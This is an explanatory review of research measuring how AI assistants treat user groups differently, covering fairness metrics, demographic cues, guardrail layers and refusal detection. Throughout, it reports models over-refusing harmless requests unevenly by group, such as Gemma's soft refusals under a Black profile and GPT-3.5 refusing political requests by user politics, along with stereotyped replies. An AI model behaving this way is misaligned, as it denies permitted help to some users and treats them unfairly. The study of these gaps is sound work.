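# Measuring disparities between user groups in AI assistant outputs, and what output-side guardrails do to them

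## What a gap between user groups is, and where a guardrail acts

Researchers increasingly measure whether AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini treat some groups of users differently from others. An assistant may decline one group's requests more often, give that group vaguer or less accurate answers, or rely on stereotypes about its members. Companies also put safeguards around the model, such as instructions to avoid bias or filters that block answers, and these can reduce, hide or increase the differences between groups. The methods for measuring these differences come partly from older research on automated decisions about loans, bail and hiring, whose definitions of fairness need some adaptation to apply to assistants.

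In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma-3-12B, a small downloadable Google model, to complete about 2,200 unfinished sentences. One began with the name of Jesse Jackson Jr., a former US congressman. When the user introduced himself as a white male sales executive, the model wrote that Jackson had resigned during an investigation into misuse of campaign funds and had later served time in prison. When only the word "White" in the user's message was changed to "Black", the model mentioned "legal troubles" and the resignation, left out the prison term, and gave a friendly offer of more detail.

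One pair of answers is weak evidence, because a model can reply differently each time it receives the same message. The totals, which are more reliable, also differ: Gemma failed to complete the sentence for 28.9% of prompts under the Black profile and 20.7% under the white one. Nearly all of these failures were soft refusals, in which a model avoids the task without saying no. Typically, Gemma asked the user to "provide the full prompt". Haq and Saldías attribute these failures to safety training. The sentence fragments may also have confused Gemma, but they were the same for both profiles, so confusion alone does not explain the higher failure rate under the Black profile.

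Three harms are mixed together here. First, the assistant may refuse to answer a user, which Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, treat as a matter of access. Second, a user who gets an answer may get a worse one than others do, with facts missing or wrong, as with the absent prison sentence. Third, an assistant can stereotype people or leave them out. Its answer may be fluent and complete but rely on a cliché about the user's group, or its stories and pictures may seldom include anyone like them.

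An assistant can do well on one of these and badly on another. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White", to the start of social media posts about suicidal thoughts and distress, and collected replies from six models. Refusal rates for marginalised and majority identities differed by at most 2% in all but one comparison, and no model refused the marginalised writers more. But the models explained the writers' distress differently. When one writer mentioned worries about rent, the reply to the "White" version mentioned "financial worries", while the reply to the "immigrant" version mentioned "your immigration status". On one of the two sets of posts, Gemini-3.8-Flash blamed the writer's identity in 8.7% of replies to marginalised writers, including 34% of replies to immigrants, and in 0.3% of replies to majority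 writers. Yet across the six models, fewer than 3% of replies to immigrants pointed to a support service meant for them, compared with 15–28% for gay, bisexual and trans writers. Goel and colleagues could establish only that the posts did not support the identity-based explanations, which might still have been true of some writers. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed these differences in explanations and referrals.

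### The person asking and the person described

Both experiments concern user groups, the groups that the people typing belong to. A subject group is the group that a request or output is about. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) sorts prompts by the community they mention and reports that models sometimes decline harmless prompts merely because they mention a religious or ethnic group. A Muslim and an atheist who ask the same question about Islam may then get the same refusal, so treatment differs by subject group but not by user group. In practice the two kinds of disparity can overlap, because people often ask about their own communities.

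*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of how ChatGPT responds to users' names, distinguishes "first-person" fairness, which is owed to the user, from "third-person" fairness, which is owed to someone the system judges. The study concentrates on the user because people probably use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. Third-person fairness still matters in medicine, where a clinician using the system may be content with an answer that harms the patient. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed the decision in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model. One chat can raise both concerns, as when a user asks for help with a reference letter for a colleague.

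### Adapting fairness measures to free text

Demographic parity requires a system to give the favourable decision to the same share of every group. Equalised odds requires the system's rates of correct and mistaken approval to be the same in every group. Under equalised odds, a lender would approve the same share of each group's borrowers who would repay, and the same share of each group's borrowers who would default. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) write in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that hardly anyone considers demographic parity sufficient for fairness by itself. They also doubt that either standard can certify a general-purpose assistant as fair, because each assumes a particular task and population, and an assistant has no fixed set of tasks or populations.

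A more basic obstacle is that both standards need a decision to count, and equalised odds also needs a right answer to check it against. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* that most prompts to a generative system have an enormous range of proper responses. If a user asks for a story about a chief executive, the character has no true gender or race. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Should Be Generated?* that no single output is an error, and only the pattern over many outputs can be assessed. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) add in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* that it is often unclear how a given text harms or benefits anyone. A loan denial clearly harms the applicant, whereas a slightly simpler explanation of a tax form might help one reader and patronise another.

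The usual way around this is to turn each answer into a number before comparing groups. The number may record whether the model refused, how many facts it got right, or whether a story's main character is a woman. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) defines the resulting standard as requiring that a chosen statistic of the outputs differ between two groups by no more than a set tolerance. It objects that such statistics suit numerical outputs better than long text. The objection is fair, because the comparison misses any difference between answers that the number doesn't capture.

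Fairness criteria for classifiers apply more directly to refusals than to other assistant outputs, since one can often say in advance whether a request deserves a refusal. Suppose two groups each send 90 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones. The assistant refuses all 10 of group A's harmful requests and none of its harmless ones. For group B, it refuses 5 harmful requests and 5 harmless ones. Both groups have a refusal rate of 10%, so demographic parity holds. Equalised odds fails because the error rates differ. The false refusal rate (the share of harmless requests refused) is 0% for group A and 5.6% for group B, and the harmful compliance rate (the share of harmful requests carried out) is 0% for group A and 50% for group B.

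### The gap as a number

A group gap can be built from any measurable property of an output. Let *m* be that property, let there be *n* requests, and let *y*<sub>*i,g*</sub> be the answer to request *i* when a member of group *g* sends it. Then

$$M_g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(y_{i,g}), \qquad \text{gap}=\max_g M_g-\min_g M_g .$$

The gap is the highest group average of the property minus the lowest, with each average taken over the same requests. In the Gemma experiment, *m* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The model refused 637 of 2,201 requests under the Black profile, 455 under the white one and 414 under a Singaporean one, so the averages are 28.9%, 20.7% and 18.8%, and the gap is 10.1 percentage points.

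The choice of *m* can reverse the result. If it counts only outright refusals, the totals fall to 7 for the Black profile, 15 for the white and 6 for the Singaporean, so the white user fares worst. These counts are too small to be strong evidence, but an auditor who searched only for phrases like "I cannot" would have reported only them.

The groups also need to be compared on the same requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* warns that some communities appear more often in the toxic parts of test sets than in the benign parts, so a raw refusal rate partly reflects which prompts mention which communities. A gap also doesn't measure how well the groups are served. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which concerns assistants that handle images as well as text, notes that a model can achieve a small gap by performing poorly for everyone. It therefore divides the average score by one plus the gap. A model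 with an average of 0.80 and a gap of 0.10 then scores 0.73, while a model that gives every group 0.40 scores 0.40.

Some studies divide the two rates instead of subtracting them, and the two methods can rank the same systems in opposite orders. *VISTA* (2026) provides a real example in its data on how often models refused questions about photographs of people from five demographic groups (subject groups). The table shows two models from that paper alongside two invented pairs of rates.

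| Case | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, low rates | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2.00 |
| Invented, high rates | 41% | 42% | 1 point | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.8 points | 2.00 |
| Qwen2-VL | 35.4% | 50.8% | 15.4 points | 1.44 |

GPT-4o-mini is the more unequal model by ratio, but Qwen2-VL is far more unequal by difference. Per thousand requests, Qwen2-VL refuses the worst-off group 154 more times than the best-off group, compared with 8 more times for GPT-4o-mini. A ratio also depends on whether refusals or answers are counted. Refusal rates of 2% and 1% have a ratio of 2, while the corresponding answer rates of 98% and 99% have a ratio of only 1.01. The difference is one percentage point in both cases. When rates are very low, a handful of cases can also change the ratio substantially. The difference is the better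 default for judging how many people a gap affects, and a ratio is hard to interpret without the two rates.

### The layers of a served system

What a user meets is rarely a bare model. It is a served system, the model together with everything the operator has put around it. A request typically passes through these layers, though a given product may lack some of them:

1. System instructions. The operator places text ahead of the user's message to set rules and tone. An instruction to avoid bias usually goes here.
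2. An input filter. It checks the request and can stop it before it reaches the model. Often it is a guard model, a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe.
3. The model. Its own tendency to refuse comes largely from post-training, the later training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant, often with the help of human ratings.
4. An output filter (output-side). It checks the finished answer and may withhold it or put a fixed message in its place.
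5. A rewriter (output-side). A language model, sometimes the same one again, edits the answer before the user gets it.

An output-side guardrail blocks, replaces or rewrites what the model has produced and leaves the model unchanged. System instructions also leave the model unchanged, but they act before it writes anything. Filters are attractive largely because, as Hao and colleagues observe, retraining takes time and money, while an operator can add a filter quickly.

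A refusal can therefore start in several places, and the user often cannot tell which. In an extreme example from *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, a content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through. Counting the blocked attempts as failures would have made the model look unable to solve the puzzles.

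Outsiders have to infer from the form of a refusal whether it came from a guardrail or from the model itself. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models about political figures and sorted the refusals into error messages, canned replies that recur word for word, and individually written replies. They assume that the first two come from guardrails and the third from the model's training. Error messages are decent evidence of a guardrail, though they can misstate the reason for the refusal. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek often returned the error "Content Exists Risk" to developers and classed it as an invalid request, though the request was valid. Canned replies are weaker evidence. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals from GPT-4o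 that gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. Either a filter or a model that had learned one stock sentence in training could produce that repetition.

Studies differ in whether they separate a model's refusals from a filter's blocks, which makes their results harder to compare. Haq and Saldías ran Gemma on their own machines to keep out hidden moderation layers, so the refusals they recorded came from the model itself. Goel and colleagues counted replies withheld by the provider's filter as refusals, which matches what users experience but mixes the filter's effect with the model's.

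Testing each layer separately is not enough either because, as Anthis and colleagues stress, a system made of fair parts can still be unfair. Suppose an input filter stops 10% of the requests from each of two groups, and the model, tested without the filter, also refuses 10% from each. If the filter and the model object to the same requests in one group, 10% of that group's requests are refused. If they object to different requests in the other group, 20% are refused. The served system then has a gap of 10 points, although neither layer has a gap on its own. An output filter can also bring the served gap down to zero while the underlying disparity, the difference in what the model produces before the filter acts, stays as large as it was. To detect this, a researcher needs the model's answers from before the filter, and with a closed product usually only the company has them.

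## How a test tells the model which group the user belongs to

A language model can infer a user's group only from text, which includes the request, any earlier conversation, and whatever the operator has added, such as a name or a note from a past chat. To compare groups of users, a researcher therefore has to put a signal of group membership into that text. The size of the measured gap between groups, and sometimes its direction, depends on which signal the researcher picks.

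### Paired prompts

Most of these tests use paired prompts. The researcher starts with a request whose right answer should not depend on who is asking. In one request used by Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, the user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. The researcher then makes copies that differ only in the group signal. One copy might carry a note that the user's name is Tyrone, and another a name more common among white Americans. The model answers each copy several times, because its replies vary even when the text doesn't. Finally, the researcher compares the answers within each request and averages the differences over all requests. With *k* answers to each version of request *i*, and *m* again standing for the measured property,

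$$d_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m(y_{i,A,j})-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m(y_{i,B,j}), \qquad \text{gap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i .$$

If the model refuses 3 times out of 10 for group A and once out of 10 for group B, *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is 0.2. This gap has a sign, so it shows which group fares worse, unlike the highest average minus the lowest.

Comparing groups on the same request matters because outputs usually vary far more between requests than between groups. In Haq and Saldías's Gemma experiment, the sentence the model had to complete accounted for about 97% of the variation in refusals that profile and topic did not explain. If one group had asked about anarchists and the other about actors, the difference in refusals would have come mostly from what they asked about.

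Small changes of wording can also create or remove a gap. Eloundou and colleagues describe a request for 5 projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's choice between the two varied with the user's name, but the difference disappeared when the request was for "some" projects instead of "5". Researchers therefore need many requests and several versions of each signal. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) used 1,666 questions, five variants of each signal and three answers per prompt, for a total of more than ten million answers from seven models.

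A well-designed paired test gives strong evidence that the edit to the text caused the change in the answers. It is weaker evidence about causal fairness, which would require the same treatment if the user had belonged to another group. A person who had grown up in another group might have a different name, but might also phrase the question differently or ask about something else. The notation in Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, makes the problem clear. Let *t* be the task, *g* the group, *x* the words the user types and *ŷ* the answer. Then

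$$P(\hat{y}\mid t,g)=\sum_x P(x\mid t,g)\,P(\hat{y}\mid x).$$

The last two factors are how members of the group actually phrase the task and how the model responds to particular words. A test that swaps one name compares responses to two nearly identical texts, so it leaves out real differences in phrasing. A model could pass it and still serve a group badly because it handles that group's usual phrasing poorly. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that name tests miss such differences in style and topic.

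Zhong and colleagues tried to account for differences in phrasing by having a small model, LLaMA-2-13B, rewrite requests as if a Black woman or a white man had asked them. But this replaces the way people write with a model's imitation of it. Weeber and colleagues cite a comparison in which personas generated by language models contained far more racial markers than personas written by people.

Some differences are fair. A model should use the right name in a letter, and some medical advice should depend on sex. Tonneau and colleagues avoided having to separate fair differences from unfair ones by choosing only questions whose answers should not depend on race or gender.

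### Names

Researchers borrowed the name test from economists, who had sent employers matching job applications under different names. The test is easy to run, and real chats sometimes include users' names. According to Eloundou and colleagues, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats in 2024.

But names are poor stand-ins for race and gender. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues point out that Germans associate "Kevin" with a lower social class, that South Indian names often indicate caste, and that Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's in Germany. In the United States, Black and white parents choose many of the same names. Gautam and colleagues also cite a study that checked name-based classifiers against how nearly 20,000 people described themselves. The classifiers mislabelled Filipino, Black, Middle Eastern and North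 African people 55–75% of the time, and white, Chinese and Korean people less than 10% of the time.

Those error rates are less damaging to paired tests than they look, because a paired test measures how a model reacts to a name, not whether the name correctly identifies someone's group. They matter more when researchers apply the result to real users. Researchers usually pick names with unusually strong associations. Weeber and colleagues, for example, required that 90% of a name's bearers in North Carolina's voter records share the attribute it was meant to signal. The result may not hold for a Black user called Michael. Some groups also can't be signalled by name at all. Weeber and colleagues had to relabel their "non-binary" persona "unisex", because having an ambiguous name doesn't mean someone is non-binary.

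The model may also fail to recognise the user's group from the signal. Tonneau and colleagues asked three models to guess the user's race from the prompts in their experiment. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" 99% of the time when the prompt stated that identity, but only 9–36% of the time when the prompt used a name associated with Black Americans, depending on the list of names. A small gap in a name test may therefore mean that the model treats the groups alike, or only that it seldom connected the names with a group.

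Asking the model to guess is an imperfect check, though. OLMo2-7B, a small open model, never guessed "Black" from African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did.

### Stated profiles and stored memory

A stated profile, such as "I'm a Black man", is the clearest signal but probably among the least natural. Weeber and colleagues argue that users seldom tell an assistant their race or gender, whereas it often has access to their names and earlier messages. But memory features make stated profiles more realistic, since a user has to mention a detail only once for it to affect later chats.

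Memory also builds up mostly without users asking for it. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something. ChatGPT had saved the names of 63% of participants, economic details about 62% and social identity details about 57%. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that over 95% of entries were saved without an explicit request. Both teams searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed some indirect requests. Memory is becoming more automatic. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 product announcement, describes a background process that builds ChatGPT's memory from many past conversations.

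Even so, memories that state the user's race are probably uncommon. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save race or religion unless the user asks. They found that 7% of entries contained data in the legally sensitive categories, which include ethnicity, religion and health, and most of that data concerned health. Entries more typically contain jobs and other economic details, which indicate social class. *The Personalization Trap* (2025), which gave user profiles to 15 models, reports that details such as "an adjunct at a regional university" made the effects of demographics hard to isolate. Saying in a profile that the user has little schooling can by itself make answers less accurate.

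Results also depend on where the model finds the information. Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same kind of name signal either through ChatGPT's memory or through Custom Instructions, a box in which users describe themselves. They scored how much more often pairs of answers fitted a harmful gender stereotype than its reverse. Scores were about twice as high with memory, but mostly the same tasks scored highest either way.

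One remedy for confounded profiles is a neutral control. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares matched conversations on the same topics. In some, each user message contains a hint about race, gender or age, such as a food or a hobby. In others, personal details that suggest no group replace the hints. This separates the effect of signalling a group from the effect of giving any personal detail.

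### Dialect and language

Dialect is a more natural signal than a profile, since it is part of how the user writes. But a researcher can't change the dialect without rewriting the request, which also changes its vocabulary, formality and reading level. Tonneau and colleagues used a language model to translate requests into AAVE and had a native speaker review the results. The AAVE versions scored as easier to read, and reading level helped predict the answers in all nine combinations of task and model. Dialect is also an imperfect proxy for race, because many Black Americans don't speak AAVE and some AAVE speakers aren't Black.

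Switching languages changes even more. Language is a loose signal of nationality, since a user who writes in Portuguese could be from Brazil, Portugal or Angola. A poor answer in Hausa may also reflect how little Hausa was in the model's training data, regardless of what the model associates with Nigerians. The user gets a worse answer in either case, but better Hausa training would fix only the model's weak Hausa, not its associations with Nigerians.

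### One group, several signals

Weeber and colleagues give an example in which Gemma-3-27B answered a health question. It answered yes when it had no information about the user, and yes for every gender when the signal was an earlier conversation. When users stated their gender with "I am", it answered no to all of them. When the only signal was a name, it answered yes to the man and no to the others. Whether an auditor found a gender gap would therefore have depended on which signal the test used.

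Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice to compare signals of a user's group: names, dialect, earlier conversations and stated identities. They measured how each signal changed the answers relative to having no signal. The type of signal mattered more than the group it pointed to. The changes had an average correlation of 0.98 between Black and white versions of the same signal, but 0.66 between different signals of the same group.

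The choice of signal can reverse an audit's conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two signals gave racial gaps in opposite directions, and by more than chance would readily explain. The direction of the gap found with a single signal differed from that found with most of the other signals in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. The models could answer only with yes, no or a number, so these percentages may not apply to longer answers. Weeber and colleagues included a writing task and also found that the choice of signal could change the conclusion. Explicit statements generally produced larger gaps than subtler signals, so an audit that relies on stated profiles may exaggerate the gaps most users encounter.

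### Stated identity against dialect in Gemma

Haq and Saldías tested whether models react to what users state about themselves or to how they write. They used Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, a small downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models had to complete sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, each in a single sentence. Each opening came with six versions of the instruction. Three were in standard English and introduced the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. The other three gave no profile and were in standard English, AAVE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The design called for about 26,600 answers, one per model for each opening and version.

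Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusals, out of 2,201 prompts per version, were as follows:

| Version of the instruction | Soft refusals | Hard (outright) refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black profile, standard English | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| White profile, standard English | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Singaporean profile, standard English | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| No profile, standard English | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
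| No profile, AAVE | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| No profile, Singlish | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

After adjusting for the difficulty of each opening, Haq and Saldías estimate that a stated Black identity raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with a stated white one. A stated Singaporean identity lowered it by 1.8 points, so Gemma did not simply favour the majority group. Refusals were rare in both dialects, but the answers were slightly more negative. Haq and Saldías conclude that identity words trigger safety-trained behaviour and dialect does not, so users get better service when they write in a group's dialect than when they state that they belong to the group.

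The evidence for a gap between the Black and white profiles is good, because only one word changed and Gemma refused 182 more times. The conclusion about dialect is much weaker, because the dialect prompts also left out the profile. Without a profile, the refusal rate was 4.5% for standard English and 5.4% for AAVE. Removing the profile therefore explains almost the whole drop from 28.9%, and AAVE itself did not lower the rate. Only Singlish had a lower rate than standard English without a profile.

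This is hard to see in the statistical analysis, because it treats standard English as the white user's "dialect". For white users, the main estimate for dialect (about 98% lower odds of refusal) therefore compares two standard English prompts, one with a profile and one without.

Adding the white profile raised the refusal rate by 16 points, about twice the difference between the white and Black profiles. Part of the reason could be the odd wording, "I'm White Male and a Sales Executive". The profile prompts also included "I need help with this", but the dialect prompts asked for help too and drew few refusals. A profile that gave only the man's job would have helped separate the effect of mentioning race from that of having a profile at all. No prompt combined a profile with a dialect, so the experiment can't show what happens when an AAVE speaker's race is already in the assistant's memory.

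The dialect instructions were also artificial. Haq and Saldías wrote them with help from language models and checked them against linguistic guides, rather than having native speakers write them. The AAVE instruction, as printed, contains the garbled phrase "hit with a me". The sentence opening stayed in standard English. Each dialect had only one instruction, so the low rate for Singlish could come from the dialect or from that instruction's wording.

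It is also unclear what should count as a refusal. Soft refusals made up 98% of Gemma's total, and asking for the rest of the prompt is a sensible reply to a fragment such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". Haq and Saldías checked 504 answers by hand and found that their keyword search almost always identified failures to complete the sentence. This confirms that Gemma failed to do the task, but doesn't show that safety training was the cause.

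They also point to 706 openings that Gemma completed in some versions and refused in others. With one answer per version, chance would produce some of these mixed results. Their separate test on the mixed openings adds little. It leaves out openings with the same result in every version, which can't contribute to a gap, so it divides the same 182 extra refusals by a smaller total. The Black profile did receive more requests for clarification, and having to repeat oneself is a burden whatever the cause.

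The increase in negative content was small. Haq and Saldías used a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, the probability that a text portrays people negatively, and subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. Compared with plain standard English, this difference was 0.006 higher for AAVE and 0.016 higher for Singlish. A higher score can also reflect an accurate mention of a crime. In the Jesse Jackson Jr. example, Gemma's output included his prison term when the instruction was in AAVE, but only his father and his time in Congress when it was in Singlish. In plain standard English without a profile, the output described him as still in prison, years after his release. Because the sentence openings were harmless, these results don't show whether dialect changes how Gemma responds to dangerous requests.

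Haq and Saldías warn that an assistant that remembers a user's race might apply the same penalty in every later chat. Their text places the profile in the system instructions, but their printed template shows it next to the request. The comparison of memory with Custom Instructions suggests that this difference can matter. Qwen's lack of refusals is another reason not to generalise from Gemma. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026), a small test with 450 answers to mental health questions, also found no refusals, whether users said they were straight or LGBTQIA+ or gave no identity. The stated identity still affected the answers. The model mentioned it in 39 of 50 cases for LGBTQIA+ users and in 2 for straight users.

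## Gaps in refusal rates

A refusal gap is the difference between groups in the share of requests that an assistant refuses. The result depends on what the researcher counts as a refusal and on whether the requests should have been refused, so the gap is harder to measure than yes-or-no scoring makes it seem.

### Detecting refusals

Most studies collect too many answers for people to read, so researchers use a program to identify refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three common methods: searching for key phrases, running a classifier trained to recognise refusals, and using an LLM judge, a language model that rates the answers.

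A keyword search takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it ignores context. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models against malicious retraining, counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of six phrases, including "sorry", "can't" and "it is not". This rule would misclassify a forecast that "it is not going to rain" as a refusal, along with almost any letter of apology the model writes. The search also misses refusals in unexpected wording, such as a polite change of subject.

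Trained classifiers detect refusals more accurately than phrase matching. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), WildGuard, a guard model that can also label refusals, agreed with the consensus of three human readers on 96.3% of answers, while phrase matching agreed on 90.0%. The readers disagreed among themselves about answers that asked for clarification, corrected the question's premise, or stated a limitation before giving some help.

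An LLM judge can sort such cases, but someone has to choose its rules. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) had its judge, Claude Opus 4.7, label an evasive reply without substance as a refusal and a request for missing text as ambiguous. Under those rules, many of the soft refusals that Haq and Saldías counted for Gemma would probably have been labeled ambiguous.

"Partial refusal" has no settled meaning either. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, use it for an answer that does what the user asked but adds a disclaimer or an ethical warning. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, have a category called "degraded assistance" for generic guidance that leaves out usable detail, so the user gets very little. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) adds a separate category for irrelevant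 or nonsensical answers, so that a model's incompetence doesn't inflate its refusal rate.

Counting full, partial and soft refusals separately is more useful than reporting one total. If an assistant refuses 10% of one group's requests outright and evades 10% of another's, the totals match, but users in the second group may not realise that the assistant has refused them and may waste time trying again.

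Detection errors do the most damage when they differ between groups. Let *r*<sub>*g*</sub> be the true refusal rate for group *g*, *s*<sub>*g*</sub> the share of refusals that the detector catches, and *f*<sub>*g*</sub> the share of ordinary answers that it wrongly counts as refusals. The measured rate is then

$$\hat{r}_g=s_g\,r_g+f_g\,(1-r_g).$$

If *s* and *f* are the same for both groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by *s* − *f*. With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8.5 points, so the detector understates the gap but keeps its direction. If *s* differs between groups, the detector can create a gap or hide one.

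A refusal detector can miss more refusals for one group than for another, as happened in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), a study of how small models answer prompts about North Koreans and Americans. In one of its two tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The first search pattern looked for "can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed 20 refusals that used a curly one, all of them about North Koreans. This reduced the measured gap from 42 percentage points to 8. The team noticed and corrected the error, but a similar one could easily go unnoticed in a study that doesn't check its detector separately for each group.

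### False refusals and harmful compliance

Whether a refusal is a fault depends on the request, so a single refusal rate can't show whether a model treats a group well. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* audits 21 downloadable models, using a judge to label every answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. It uses these labels to calculate a false refusal rate on harmless prompts and a harmful compliance rate, which it defines as the share of toxic prompts that get an unsafe answer.

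The harmful compliance rate can be lower than the share of toxic prompts that a model doesn't refuse, because the model can answer some of them safely, for instance by correcting the false premise of a bigoted question.

A high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model blocks the right requests. Across the audited models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had a correlation of only −0.03 with the rate of giving unsafe answers to toxic ones. On OR-Bench, a test made up mostly of harmless prompts that look unsafe, the small Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, had rates of 0.8% and 0.2%.

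The false refusal rate is also more dependable than the harmful compliance rate. When two LLM judges rated the same answers, their estimates had a correlation of 0.99 for false refusal but 0.36 for harmful compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Their ratings differed mainly on answers that opened with a disclaimer or gave indirect help.

Even with a perfect detector, comparing raw refusal rates can mislead when the prompts about one group are more toxic than those about another. Suppose a model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention:

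| | Prompts about group A | Prompts about group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that are toxic | 80% | 20% |
| Refusal rate on toxic prompts | 90% | 90% |
| Refusal rate on harmless prompts | 10% | 10% |
| Raw refusal rate | 74% | 26% |
| Refusal rate if half of each group's prompts were toxic | 50% | 50% |

The raw rate for group A is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, and for group B it is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. The gap of 48 points comes entirely from the prompts. To remove it, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* gives every group the same mix:

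$$\text{adjusted rate}_g=\sum_{t\in\{\text{harmless},\,\text{toxic}\}}P(\text{refusal}\mid g,t)\,P(t),$$

where *P*(*t*) is the share of each type of prompt in the whole test set. The audit then subtracts the adjusted rate from the raw one and interprets a positive result as "over-protection" of the group. That interpretation is mistaken. In the example, the result would be +24 points for group A and −24 for group B, although the model treats prompts about both groups identically. The subtraction shows how far the prompt mix distorts the raw rate. In the audit's own data the distortion was small, at most about 1.2 points for any group, because roughly half of the prompts in the test set it used for these comparisons were toxic.

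An adjusted refusal rate can still hide unequal treatment, because extra refusals of harmless prompts can offset missing refusals of toxic ones. It is safer to compare false refusal and harmful compliance separately, ideally on paired prompts, since the harmless prompts about one group may look much riskier than those about another.

### When refusals depend on the user

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) was an early large test of whether refusals depend on the user. The model tested was GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT and is now long out of date. Each chat opened with a short biography of the user, followed by a sensitive request. ChatGPT wrote five biographies for each group, and the groups were defined by politics, age, gender, ethnicity or support for an American football team. The requests included 30 with a left-wing slant, 30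 with a right-wing slant and 45 for restricted information, such as how to make a fake online account look legitimate.

GPT-3.5 was more willing to argue for positions that the user probably shared:

| Request | Refusal rate for conservative users | Refusal rate for liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing | 44% | 76% |
| Left-wing | 68% | 40% |

When the request was for a policy to arm teachers, GPT-3.5 refused liberal users 37 times out of 50 and never refused conservative users. Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some users and answered for others, which made differences easier to find, so these rates don't show how often it refused political requests in general. But the political gaps are large, and GPT-3.5 refused liberal users more often for one kind of request and conservative users more often for the other, so a general reluctance to help one side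 can't explain them.

The demographic results are weaker. GPT-3.5 refused requests for restricted information more often from women than from men, from younger users than from older ones, and from Asian Americans than from other ethnic groups. But the rate of these refusals also differed significantly between two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group. Each group had only five biographies, so the details of particular biographies may account for part of the demographic gap. For example, the Asian American biographies always named the family's country of origin, while the Black and white ones often didn't.

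The same caution applies to the result in the paper's title. Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers met more refusals than fans of any other team, including 5% more than Philadelphia Eagles fans when asking for restricted information. But the league has 32 teams, and one of them would rank highest even if the differences were due to chance. The evidence is stronger that GPT-3.5 inferred fans' politics from their team. The more a team's real supporters leaned Republican, the more the pattern of refusals for its fans resembled the pattern for conservative users (a correlation of 0.42).

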